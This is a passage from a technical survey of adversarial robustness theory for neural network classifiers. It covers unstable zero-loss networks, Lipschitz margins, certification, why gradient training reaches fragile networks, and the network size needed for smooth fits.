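For n = 20 and ε = 1, the proof spreads half of the probability evenly over the 2²⁰ corners of a cube, whose coordinates are all ±1/√20, or about ±0.224. These inputs have label 1 and lie at distance 1 from the origin. The other half falls on points at the same distance but outside a cube twice as wide, so at least one coordinate is beyond ±0.447. These have label 0. Inputs with different labels are therefore more than 0.223 apart.

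With ReLUs, the unstable network f computes the score

s(x) = −Σ [max(xᵢ − 0.224, 0) + max(−xᵢ − 0.224, 0)].

This adds up how far each coordinate extends beyond the cube and negates the total. The score is 0 in the cube and negative outside it, so the network returns 1 only for inputs in the cube or on its surface. Every label-1 example is a corner of the cube, so it lies on the decision boundary. A small change keeps the example's label only if it moves no coordinate outwards, and a random change has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of doing that.

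The stable network g uses 0.335 instead of 0.224, which puts its boundary midway between the corners and the nearest possible coordinate of a label-0 point.

| | f, smaller cube | g, larger cube |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on training and validation data | 0 | 0 |
| Robust radius at label-1 examples | 0 | 0.112 |
| Robust radius at label-0 examples | at least 0.223 | at least 0.111 |
| Expected errors on 1,000 examples after random changes of up to 0.1 | about 500 | 0 |

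The number of unstable examples is the number with label 1, which has the same distribution as the number of heads in M fair coin tosses. The probability bound in the theorem comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely such a count is to fall far below M/2.

### Loss and weight size

Both networks, f and g, have zero training loss and zero validation loss. More validation data from the same distribution would not help tell the networks apart, because both are correct on every input the distribution can produce.

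To bring the two networks' parameters closer together, the proof multiplies the input to each hidden unit by a positive constant κ. This multiplies the score by κ, so every label and robust radius stays the same. The networks have identical weights, and their biases differ by about 0.112κ, which is about 0.0001 for κ = 0.001 and 112 for κ = 1,000.

This closeness is partly an effect of scale. The ratio of bias to weight in each hidden unit determines where the boundary lies, and it is always 0.224 in f and 0.335 in g. At κ = 1, the biases differ by 0.112, which is also the distance between the two boundaries along each coordinate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a tiny adjustment can make a network with weights of ordinary size unstable.

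A penalty on large weights cannot distinguish the stable network from the unstable one either, because κ can be arbitrarily small in both. At equal κ, a penalty that also covers biases is even slightly lower for the unstable network, because its biases are smaller.

The same scaling explains why a small Lipschitz constant before the threshold does not help. The Lipschitz constant of f's score is κ√20, so κ = 0.001 reduces it to about 0.0045. But the score at the corners is zero, so the guaranteed radius m/L is still zero. Bastounis and colleagues remark that small Lipschitz constants can make the problem worse, though in this construction they only make the weights of f and g more alike.

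A Lipschitz limit also does little to restrict classification, because any network's score can be scaled down to meet the limit without changing the labels it predicts. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100 with random labels, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on them.

Scaling has also caused errors in a practical certifier, a program that checks whether input changes up to a given size can alter a network's output. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This does not meaningfully change the network's Lipschitz constants, but an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues computed far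 smaller values because of a bug. It reported that the network was correct and robust to L2 changes of 1.58 on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

Experiments with trained networks also suggest that weight size is a poor guide to stability. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training labels. In networks with eight hidden layers, the average distance to the decision boundary, estimated with attacks, rose with width, as did the average output margin divided by an estimated Lipschitz constant. Standard weight norms followed a different pattern and did not track test accuracy as well. However, the attacks give only upper limits on the distances. The networks also differed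 in size, so the experiment does not test whether weight norms can distinguish two networks of the same architecture.

### How special the example is

The data distribution is chosen for the proof, and f's boundary passes exactly through half of the data. Any cube whose faces lie between 0.224 and 0.447 from the centre would also give zero loss. If training produced a random distance in this range, the robust radius at the corners would be below 0.01 only about 4.5% of the time, and would almost never be exactly zero. The theorem proves that a network with zero loss can be unstable, but not that training is likely to produce one.

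The instability is also easy to detect without looking at the weights. Adding random noise of length up to 0.1 to the 1,000 examples causes about 500 errors in f and none in g. A loss that included one noisy copy of each example would therefore differ between the two networks, if each copy kept its original label.

Another objection is that the loss in the theorem depends only on the thresholded label, whereas practical losses use the score. They do so because a threshold has zero slope almost everywhere, which leaves gradient training without a usable gradient. The hinge loss, for example, is max(0, m − y·s(x)), where s(x) is the score, y is +1 or −1, and m is the required output margin. It is zero on every training example only if each score has the right sign and a size of at least m.

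No continuous score can produce f's labels and have zero hinge loss. The score must be negative at points arbitrarily close to each corner but cannot be negative at the corner, so it must be zero there. The loss on every label-1 example is then m. Requiring zero hinge loss therefore rules out a boundary that passes exactly through the data, but a very steep score could still meet the margin m with a boundary a billionth of a unit away.

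Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 removes this possibility, because zero hinge loss then guarantees a robust radius of at least m at every training example. In the 20-dimensional example, the score 0.335 − max |xᵢ| satisfies this limit. It is about 0.112 at the corners and below −0.111 at every label-0 point, so it achieves zero loss for m = 0.11. Its sign gives the same labels as g. Bastounis and colleagues argue that neither a small Lipschitz constant nor a nonzero margin between the classes solves the problem. Each can fail alone, but requiring an output margin from a score with a limited Lipschitz constant does solve it for the training examples.

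On real data, choosing the required margin involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Béthune and colleagues found that loss settings control this trade-off in networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One such setting is the temperature τ in the cross-entropy loss, which multiplies the score before the loss turns it into a probability. Lowering τ produces larger guaranteed radii, but also a looser fit to the labels and lower accuracy. With well-chosen loss settings, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

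### Class stability

Liu and Hansen propose measuring the stability of a labelling rule by distance in input space, because the rule's Lipschitz constant is infinite if the label jumps at a border between classes. If a gap separates the classes, the constant is finite but depends on the arbitrary numbers used as labels. It is a thousand times larger for labels 0 and 1,000 than for 0 and 1.

Their alternative, class stability, is the integral of the distance to the decision boundary over the whole input domain. For a classifier on the interval from −1 to 1 that switches labels at 0, the distance is |x| and the integral is 1. Moving the switch to −1/2 raises the integral to 1.25, because more of the interval is far from the boundary. A second version ignores label changes on sets with zero volume, such as a single isolated point with a different label.

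Liu and Hansen prove that stable networks exist in this sense. For any measurable labelling rule on a bounded, closed domain, there is a network whose class stability, by the second version of the measure, is at most a chosen amount below the rule's own. The network disagrees with the rule only on a set of arbitrarily small volume, and matches it on any given finite set of points that are a positive distance from the boundary.

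Another theorem by Liu and Hansen guarantees a network that is correct at every point more than ε from the rule's boundary. The proof gives each label a score equal to the distance to the boundary where that label is correct and 0 elsewhere. These scores are continuous, so a large enough network can approximate them to within ε/2. At those points, the network's score for the correct label is then above ε/2 and its other scores are below ε/2. Training usually does not reach this solution because, as they note, the loss compares the network's scores with the labels, not with these distances. They leave open whether an algorithm can compute the stable networks whose existence they prove.

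Class stability does not identify the stable network in the two-cube example. Measured by volume, it is slightly higher for the unstable network, because nearly all of the domain lies outside both cubes and points there are further from the smaller one.

Von Berg and colleagues average the distance over the data distribution instead of over volume, but this does not help either. Suppose all the label-0 data lie at (1, 0, …, 0). The average distance is (0 + 0.776)/2 for f and (0.112 + 0.665)/2 for g, and both equal about 0.388 when computed from unrounded distances. For any other label-0 data the construction permits, f's average is at least as high as g's. An average can hide a robust radius of zero on half of the data, but adversarial risk counts those inputs directly.

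### Certification on a finite sample

Checking the robust radius at every available example would show that f is unstable, but would not guarantee that g is stable on future data. If the label-1 data move to the corners of the larger cube, g still classifies them correctly but fails in the same way as f.

Bastounis and colleagues also consider moving only k of the 2ⁿ corners outwards to g's boundary. A future input is then one of the moved corners with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, and arbitrarily small changes to such an input can alter its label. The probability that a sample of M examples contains none of the moved corners is (1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)ᴹ. The table gives these probabilities for n = 20 and M = 1,000.

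| Corners moved | Chance that a future input is unstable | Chance that all 1,000 examples are stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.048% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.48% | 0.8% |

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certification on datasets that grow exponentially with the dimension n. Drawing one particular corner with 95% probability takes about 6.3 million examples in 20 dimensions and about 6 × 10²³⁶ in 784. But a sample can show that unstable inputs are rare even if it contains none of them. If 1,000 fresh examples, not used to choose the network, are all stable, the share of unstable inputs is below 0.3% with 95% confidence in any dimension.

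*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) develops a statistical method of this kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of unstable ones to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, if a separate check can determine whether each input is stable. Exact checks take a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues estimate how often random changes near each input cause a failure, and accept the input if this happens rarely enough. This method can therefore accept an input that has a rare but harmful change nearby. Its estimate also doesn't apply to inputs from a different distribution.

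Another approach is to check each input as it arrives. After training, Tobler and colleagues compute once, for each pair of output scores, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of their difference. For each new output, their program certifies the label against changes of length e only if the winning score exceeds every other score by more than e times the corresponding bound. They proved the program correct in Dafny, a programming language with automated proof checking, but the proof does not cover some floating-point issues.

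The strict inequality matters for inputs on the decision boundary. The earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at every perturbation size. Tobler and colleagues could use gradient descent to find inputs that produce such outputs for models trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

An input can be stable even if a margin check fails to certify it. The ReLU score of g is zero throughout the larger cube, so a margin check using that score would certify none of the label-1 examples, even though most or all of them are stable. The score 0.335 − max |xᵢ| gives the same labels, but with it the check would certify the ordinary corners against changes of up to 0.11 and fail to certify only the moved ones.

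## Why gradient training ends at fragile networks

When stable and fragile networks can both fit every label, fragility depends on which one training reaches. A network is already fragile at the random weights where training starts, and training does not always correct this. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, for two-layer networks and some kinds of data, training ends at a network that is still fragile, even though a stable one that fits the labels exists.

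### Networks with random weights

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, study the score

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x),

where σ is the activation function, such as the ReLU, and m is the number of hidden units. The input has d coordinates and length √d. All the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, with variance 1/d in the hidden layer and 1/m in the output layer. The score therefore has a typical size of about 1, however large d and m are.

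With ReLUs, about half of the units are on at any given input, so the score's standard deviation and the length of its gradient are both about 0.71. If the score is nearly linear, the distance to the decision boundary is |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. This distance has a median of about 0.67 and is below 2.6 in 99% of random networks. An input with 3,000 coordinates has a length of about 55, so a change of about 1% of that length is typically enough to alter the label.

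It is hard to prove that the score is nearly linear along the gradient, because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score. But whether a unit is on at x depends only on the part of its weight vector that points along x, so the perpendicular part remains random and independent. Montanari and Wu use this to prove that one step along the gradient flips the sign of the score with probability tending to 1 as d and m grow, while the step becomes negligible compared with the input.

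Earlier theorems applied only to networks of limited width. Daniely and Shacham (2020) required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) showed that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example for two-layer ReLU networks with up to about exp(d^0.24) units, and Bartlett and colleagues (2021) extended this to more layers with a similar limit. These limits left open whether extremely wide random networks are more stable. Montanari and Wu's theorem has no upper limit on width and covers most activation functions in use.

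However, the scale of the inputs can matter. If σ(t) = max(t − 1, 0) and the inputs are much shorter than √d, every hidden unit outputs zero, so a small change to the input does not affect the network's output.

These theorems do not settle whether trained networks are fragile. A random network does not fit the training labels, and training may change the properties of the weights that make it fragile.

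### Training that barely moves the weights

A very wide network can fit its training data even if each hidden unit's weights hardly move from their random starting values. Theorists call this lazy training and study it because the network stays almost linear in its weights, which lets them prove that training reaches low training and test error.

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that two-layer ReLU networks are still fragile when their hidden weights stay close to their starting values. The lazy region contains every network in which each hidden weight vector is within C/√m of its starting point, where m is the number of hidden units and C is a constant. For any given input of length 1 with d coordinates, it is very likely that moving the input by one gradient step of length on the order of 1/√d flips the sign of the score for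 every network in the region.

In the proof, the score at the input is at most a constant, while its gradient has length at least √d/4. Training within the lazy region can switch only about √m of the m units on or off at a given input, so most of the original gradient remains. The gradient also changes little over the short step needed to change the score's sign, so the score falls almost linearly along that step.

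The theorem covers every network in the region, so no training method, including adversarial training, can find a robust one there. Wang and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues' (2019) convergence theorem for adversarial training assumes that a robust network exists in a similar region. Their own result suggests that this assumption may be false.

The theorem applies only to networks with a width between d^2.4 and a constant multiple of exp(d^0.24). For a 28 × 28 image (d = 784), d^2.4 is about 8.8 million, while exp(d^0.24) is only about 141. If the constant is 1, no width is in this range until d reaches about three million. The evidence for images therefore comes from experiments.

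Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images resized to d pixels, with d ranging from 25 to 784. They stopped training before any weight vector left the lazy region, and every network still had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped the label shrank roughly as 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. Letting the weights move further made this step larger.

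They then used adversarial training and moved the weights back into the permitted region after each update. With 1,000 hidden units and weight vectors that could move by up to 0.316, robust accuracy fell to zero once the permitted input change was slightly above 5/√d (about 0.18 for the full images). At d = 784 and a permitted input change of 0.2, networks became completely robust to projected gradient descent attacks if their weight vectors could move slightly further than about 25/√m. The fragility in these experiments therefore came from the restriction on the weights, and letting the weights move further could remove it.

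Fully trained networks can leave the lazy region because their weights keep growing as the loss approaches zero. The theorem still applies if all the hidden weights grow in proportion, but not if their directions change substantially.

### A stable network with one unit per example

Vardi and colleagues analyse the end of training instead. Their m training inputs have length √d and labels of 1 or −1, and the network has the form

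f(x) = v₁·max(w₁·x + b₁, 0) + … + v_k·max(w_k·x + b_k, 0),

where k is the number of hidden units. Training sets all the weights and biases.

They first construct a stable network with one hidden unit for each training example. It requires only that different inputs do not point in nearly the same or opposite directions, meaning |xᵢ·xⱼ| ≤ γd for some γ below 1. The unit for example j has

- output weight vⱼ = yⱼ
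- hidden weights wⱼ = 2xⱼ / (d(1 − γ))
- bias bⱼ = −(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

This unit receives 1 at xⱼ, so it contributes the correct label to the score. It receives −1 or less at every other training input, so it stays off there. Changing a training input by up to (1 − γ)√d/4 changes what any unit receives by at most 1/2. The correct unit therefore stays on and all the others stay off, so the predicted label does not change.

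If the inputs are all perpendicular, γ can be 0. The hidden weights are then 2xⱼ/d and the bias is −1. A change to an input must be at least √d/2 long to turn off the correct unit or turn on another one. For d = 3,000 this is about 27, which is half the length of an input.

### Why training approaches a stationary point of the margin problem

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem applies it to the exponential loss, Σ exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)), or the logistic loss, which behaves the same way when the scores are large. Let θ be the vector of all the network's parameters. Doubling θ multiplies the score by four at every input, because each term contains an output weight times a hidden weight or bias. Predicted labels and robust radii therefore depend only on the direction of θ.

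If θ has length ρ and its direction gives example i an output margin of qᵢ at length 1, the loss is Σ exp(−ρ²qᵢ). As ρ grows, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate this sum. With ρ² = 100, for example, a margin of 0.1 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as a margin of 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on raising the smallest margins relative to the size of the parameters. An equivalent problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1:

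minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of this problem, provided gradient flow classifies every training example correctly at some time. A stationary point, also known as a KKT point, satisfies

θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇_θ f(xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1.

This form reflects how training changes the parameters. Each update adds a weighted sum of the gradients yᵢ∇_θ f(xᵢ), with almost all the weight on the examples with the smallest margins. After enough training, these updates outweigh the starting values, so if the direction of θ settles, θ must point along such a sum. A stationary point need not be the best solution, or even the best one nearby.

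For a linear classifier with weights of fixed length, a larger output margin means a greater distance to the decision boundary. This is not true of a network, because the margin problem measures the size of the parameters rather than how steeply the score changes around the training inputs. A stable network may need large parameters to keep irrelevant units off.

### A direction that flips every training example

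For the hidden layer, the stationarity condition becomes

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is on at xᵢ and 0 if it is off. If the unit is exactly at its threshold, sᵢⱼ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each unit's weights are therefore a combination of training inputs, and the sign of each contribution depends on the example's label.

This makes every unit respond predictably to the label-weighted sum of the training inputs, u = y₁x₁ + … + y_mx_m. Let p be the largest |xᵢ·xₗ| for two different inputs, and let each class contain at least a fraction c of the examples. The theorem assumes m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), so d − mp is positive. The argument for an example xᵢ with label 1 is as follows.

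1. The score at xᵢ is exactly 1. If an example had a larger margin, its λ would be 0, so its score would have to come from other examples. These have small inner products with it, so at least one of them would need a very large influence on the weights. That influence would push its own margin above 1, which would force its λ to be 0 as well, a contradiction.
2. Multiplying the formula for wⱼ by u gives vⱼ Σ λ_q s_qⱼ(d + Σ y_q yₗ x_q·xₗ), where the inner sum runs over all l other than q. Each bracket is at least d − mp, so wⱼ·u has the same sign as vⱼ or is zero.
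3. Moving from xᵢ to xᵢ − ηu, with η positive, therefore never raises the input to a unit with a positive output weight, and never lowers the input to one with a negative output weight. Both effects push the score down, except that raising the input to a unit that is off has no effect until the unit turns on.
4. Units with negative output weights cannot be far below their thresholds. If such a unit is off at xᵢ, then xᵢ makes no contribution to its weights, and the other examples have small inner products with xᵢ. A first step of η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp) brings all these units at least to their thresholds.
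5. The examples with label −1 need scores of −1, which only units with negative output weights can provide. These units must therefore have enough total influence for a further step η₂, of order 1/(cm), to lower the score by at least 2. The score falls from 1 to −1 or below.

By the same argument with the signs reversed, adding z = (η₁ + η₂)u to an example with label −1 raises its score to at least 1. The perturbation is thus −z for examples with label 1 and z for examples with label −1.

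When the inputs are almost perpendicular, u has length about √(md), so z has length of order √(d/m)/c. If the condition on m holds, adding examples makes z shorter, because every example contributes to the network's response along u.

The vector z depends only on the training set and works for every stationary point, regardless of the network's width or initial weights, so the same change transfers between networks. It is also related to the universal perturbations found in practice, although adding z with a fixed sign is guaranteed to change the answers for only one of the two classes.

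### An example with 3,000 dimensions and 1,000 training inputs

Let d = 3,000 and m = 1,000, with perpendicular inputs and 500 examples in each class. Then p = 0, and the theorem allows at most 1,000 examples. Each input has length √3,000, or about 55, while √(d/m) is about 1.7. Dividing √(d/m) by c = 1/2 gives about 3.5.

The theorem shows that the length of z is of this order but does not specify the constant. From the step sizes in the proof, a length of about 8.7 is enough for the score to reach −1, and about 4.6 is enough for it to reach zero. A looser estimate at the end of the proof gives 88, which exceeds the length of the inputs and so would not be useful at this size.

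Three networks that fit all 1,000 labels show how the margin problem favors fragile ones. The table gives the squared length of each network's parameters after balancing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which makes that length as small as possible without changing the unit's output.

| Network | Squared length of parameters | Robust radius at training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with bias −1 | 2,001 | at least 27.4 |
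| One unit per example, without biases | 36.5 | 2.45 |
| One unit per class, at a stationary point | 1.53 | 1.73 |

The first network is the stable construction. If we remove its biases and halve its hidden weights, every example still scores 1 or −1, but each input is now exactly at the thresholds of the other 999 units. A small change to an input can therefore turn on hundreds of units at once whose output weights push the score toward the wrong label.

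In the third network, the unit for label 1 has weights proportional to the sum of the inputs with label 1 minus one seventh of the sum of the inputs in the other class. Its positive bias puts the other class's inputs exactly at its threshold. The other unit is the same with the classes swapped. Moving any example with label 1 by √(d/m), or 1.73, along −u lowers its score from 1 to 0.

Such a change leaves the input far from the other class. Two perpendicular training inputs are about 77 apart, so after a change of 8.7 the input is still at least 68 away from every training input with the opposite label.

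### Experiments beyond the theorem's data limit

The condition on m is restrictive for less orderly data. If the inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere, their inner products are typically of order √d, so the number of examples must grow slightly more slowly than √d. At d = 3,000, the exact condition allows only about seven or eight random inputs. Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to larger datasets if the examples with a margin of exactly 1 satisfy the same condition. The guarantee then covers only those examples, and nobody knows in advance which they are.

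The experiments on larger datasets used two-layer networks trained on random inputs with random labels. The dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the number of examples was d raised to a power between 0.5 and 1.5, so the largest dataset had about 31,600 examples. To bring the networks close to a stationary point, the learning rate was increased during training, which continued until the exponential loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

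A single direction, built from the label-weighted sum of the examples on the margin, flipped the predicted labels of all those examples with a perturbation far shorter than √d in every setting. The researchers counted an example as on the margin if its output margin was at most 10% above the smallest one, and at least 92% of the training examples qualified. With as many examples as dimensions, widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units barely changed the size of the perturbation.

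These results suggest that the limit on m comes from the method of proof. But they do not show in every case that a stable network existed and training failed to find it. The stable construction needs at least one unit per example, and in the experiments on dataset size, the networks had 1,000 units while the largest datasets had far more examples. Because the labels were random, the experiments also do not test how well or how robustly the networks classify new inputs.

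### Networks that generalise and remain fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro, 2023) studies how trained networks classify new inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same label. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as showing that a two-layer ReLU network trained for an unlimited time classifies nearly all new inputs correctly but is vulnerable to changes of order √(d/k), although another network could withstand changes of order √d.

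A lemma in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* bounds the total influence that a cluster's examples have on the network's weights, whereas the 2022 proof bounded the influence of each example separately. The argument therefore allows many examples, as long as there are few enough clusters.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer ReLU networks also have adversarial examples when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Every gradient update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace. That part keeps its random starting value, which is one source of the fragility.

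A rough example uses Wang and colleagues' random weights, with inputs of length 1 that have 784 coordinates and lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. If half of the units are on, the part of the score's gradient perpendicular to that subspace has a length of about 19, so a perpendicular change of about 0.26 is enough to reduce a score of 5 to zero. Starting from much smaller weights reduces this effect.

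Li and colleagues describe what gradient descent learns from clustered data. The k cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and have length √d. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The two-layer network has fixed output weights, and training starts from very small hidden weights.

They prove that every hidden unit comes to weight all the cluster centres of one class almost equally. They call this feature averaging. The network is then nearly proportional to

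max(Σ₊ μⱼ·x, 0) − max(Σ₋ μⱼ·x, 0),

where μⱼ is a cluster centre and the sums run over the two classes. This settles a conjecture by Min and Vidal (2024) in a slightly different setting, where the output weights are fixed. It also applies after a finite number of training steps, so it does not depend on training reaching a stationary point.

With ten clusters, five in each class, and d = 3,072, the score at a positive centre is 3,072. Subtracting ε times every positive centre and adding ε times every negative one lowers the score to 3,072(1 − 10ε), which reaches zero at ε = 0.1. At that point the change has length √(d/k), or 17.5. The random noise already in each input is longer, about 55, but it rarely causes an error because very little of it points in this direction.

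No classifier could guarantee a radius above 39 at every centre, because 39 is half the distance between two centres. The averaging network achieves about 45% of that radius with ten clusters and 14% with 100. Feature averaging therefore explains fragility well only when a class contains many distinct groups.

The theorem also requires a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion if the constant is 1. In experiments with 3,072 dimensions, ten clusters and 1,000 training examples, the units still averaged the cluster centres as predicted.

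### Labels for individual clusters

Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can prevent averaging. They trained a similar network to identify the cluster of each input, then added up the cluster probabilities within each of the two classes. Gradient descent aligned each hidden unit with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstood input changes of order √d.

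Training on detailed labels does not by itself guarantee a stable network. Li and colleagues constructed another network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly, with a training loss close to zero, but is fragile to changes of order √(d/k). Each of its units responds strongly to one cluster and less strongly to all the others in the same class. Here the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the stable solution rather than the fragile one.

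To test this on CIFAR-10, researchers grouped the ten classes into two sets of five. They took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a new two-layer network at its end. When the new network was trained with only the two group labels, its weights lined up almost equally with the average features of all five classes in a group, but with all ten class labels, they lined up mostly with one class each. The earlier layers had already been trained on the same images, so this experiment does not show that averaging occurs throughout a deep network.

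They also trained complete ResNet18 networks from random weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When tested on the same two-class task, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust to L2 attacks than those trained with two. Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result when they compared broad and fine categories on CIFAR-100. Neither experiment isolates averaging as the cause, because detailed labels can change what a network learns in other ways.

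Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks combine meaningful local features into less stable ones in more complicated ways than a simple average. Allen-Zhu and Li explain adversarial training with the principle of feature purification, which also concerns how the weights of hidden units combine features.

### When training finds a robust classifier

Gradient training can also produce robust classifiers from two-class labels alone. Min and Vidal (2025) proved this for gradient flow on orthonormal Gaussian mixtures, where the data form Gaussian clusters whose centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, attribute the result to polynomial ReLUs, which raise the output of an ordinary ReLU to a power. The guaranteed robust radius is of order 1, as is the distance between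 the clusters.

This result differs from the theorems about fragile networks mainly in its activation function. Both concern shallow networks, gradient training and data with nearly perpendicular groups, but the theorems about fragile networks use ordinary ReLUs. The settings also differ in details such as the scale of the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

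A simplified calculation shows why the power q matters. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(w·x, 0)^q, and its weights start with components of 0.01 and 0.02 along two cluster centres of the same class. Early in training, when all examples have about the same loss, gradient flow increases each component at a rate proportional to its value to the power q − 1. The table shows the two components when the larger one reaches 1.

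| Power q | Larger component | Smaller component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 |

During training, the weights of an ordinary ReLU unit move equally towards every cluster centre that activates it, so the unit averages those centres regardless of which one it was most aligned with at the start. If the ReLU is cubed, the weights grow much faster along the centre where their component is already largest, and the unit specialises in that cluster.

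The power q also makes specialised units more robust. One such network has one unit per cluster, with weights equal to the cluster's centre, no biases, and output weights of 1 or −1. With ordinary ReLUs, its robust radius at each centre is 0.41 for ten clusters but only 0.14 for 100, because many slightly active units can add up to a large error. If q is 2 or more, the radius is about 0.71 for any number of clusters, which is the best possible because it is half the distance between two centres.

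### How slowly training approaches a robust limit

A theorem about the limit of training does not show how long it takes to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues examined this with only two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label 1. Their network has two ordinary ReLUs:

f(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0).

Each class has only one example, so there are no separate features to average. Gradient flow leads to a decision boundary at 0, which gives both points the largest possible robust radius, 1. Gradient descent with finite steps approaches the same boundary, but for almost all starting weights that classify both points correctly, the gap between the robust radius and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps.

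The reason is visible once each unit is on at only one of the two points. The decision boundary is then at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

Each update changes a unit's weight and bias by the same amount, apart from the sign. The difference between the biases tends to a constant that depends on the starting values. The difference between the weights grows only like ln t, because the gradients of the exponential loss keep shrinking.

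If the biases start at zero, the boundary starts at 0, exactly where it should be, but unequal starting weights make training move it away before it slowly returns. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation and biases of zero, and 2,368 reached a small training loss. Their formula for the distribution implies that in about 10% of successful runs, the limiting difference between the biases is at least 1. Moving the boundary to within 0.01 of 0 in such a run would require the weights to differ by about 100, which would take roughly 10⁴⁴ steps at their step size of 0.05.

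This makes the exact optimum unreachable in practice, but the loss of robustness may be small. By the same rough calculation, with a difference of 1 between the biases, the boundary can come within 0.1 of the optimum after at most about 440,000 steps, which gives the network 90% of the best possible robust radius. Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies from early in training for one range of starting weights, but it guarantees an initial error of only about 0.024.

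Slow convergence also limits what the theorems about fragile networks imply for ordinary training. Vardi and colleagues' theorem describes the stationary point that gradient flow approaches in the limit, but practical training usually stops long before the loss reaches 10⁻³⁰. Li and colleagues' result on feature averaging holds after finitely many steps, but only for clustered data and under much stricter conditions on the dimension and initial weights.

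## How large a network must be to fit labels smoothly

Training can produce a stable network only if the architecture is large enough to represent one. The 2021 fixed-size theorem shows that a network can be too small for a specially built labelling rule. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2023) covers much more ordinary data with noisy labels. It proves that fitting such labels smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz constant, takes about d times as many parameters as fitting them at all, where d is the number of input coordinates.

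### Three requirements on a fit

Suppose the labels are −1 and 1. The weakest requirement is that the network's score equals the label at each of the n training inputs. Robust memorisation requires the network to give the right label throughout a ball of a chosen radius around each training input. A smooth fit must match the labels and have a small Lipschitz constant L everywhere. Since the score at each training input is 1 away from the decision threshold of 0, a smooth fit is also robust at radius 1/L.

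A robust fit need not be smooth. Suppose the input −1 has label −1 and the input 1 has label 1. The score max(−1, min(1, 100x)) has the right sign at every point less than 1 away from either input, and no larger radius is possible. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, but the score x gives the same labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Each requirement can take more parameters than the one before because it restricts the function in more places. Fitting the points doesn't restrict the function anywhere else. Robust memorisation also fixes the predicted label within a ball around each point, and smoothness further limits how fast the score can change between the balls.

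### Fitting the training inputs alone

*Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) credits Baum (1988) with showing that a two-layer network with about n/d hidden units can fit two-class labels on n points in general position, where d is the number of coordinates per point. For 60,000 inputs with 784 coordinates, that is about 77 units and 60,000 weights.

Deep networks need far fewer parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) show that deep ReLU networks can fit n reasonably separated points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. No ReLU network can do better in general. For 60,000 points, √n is about 245.

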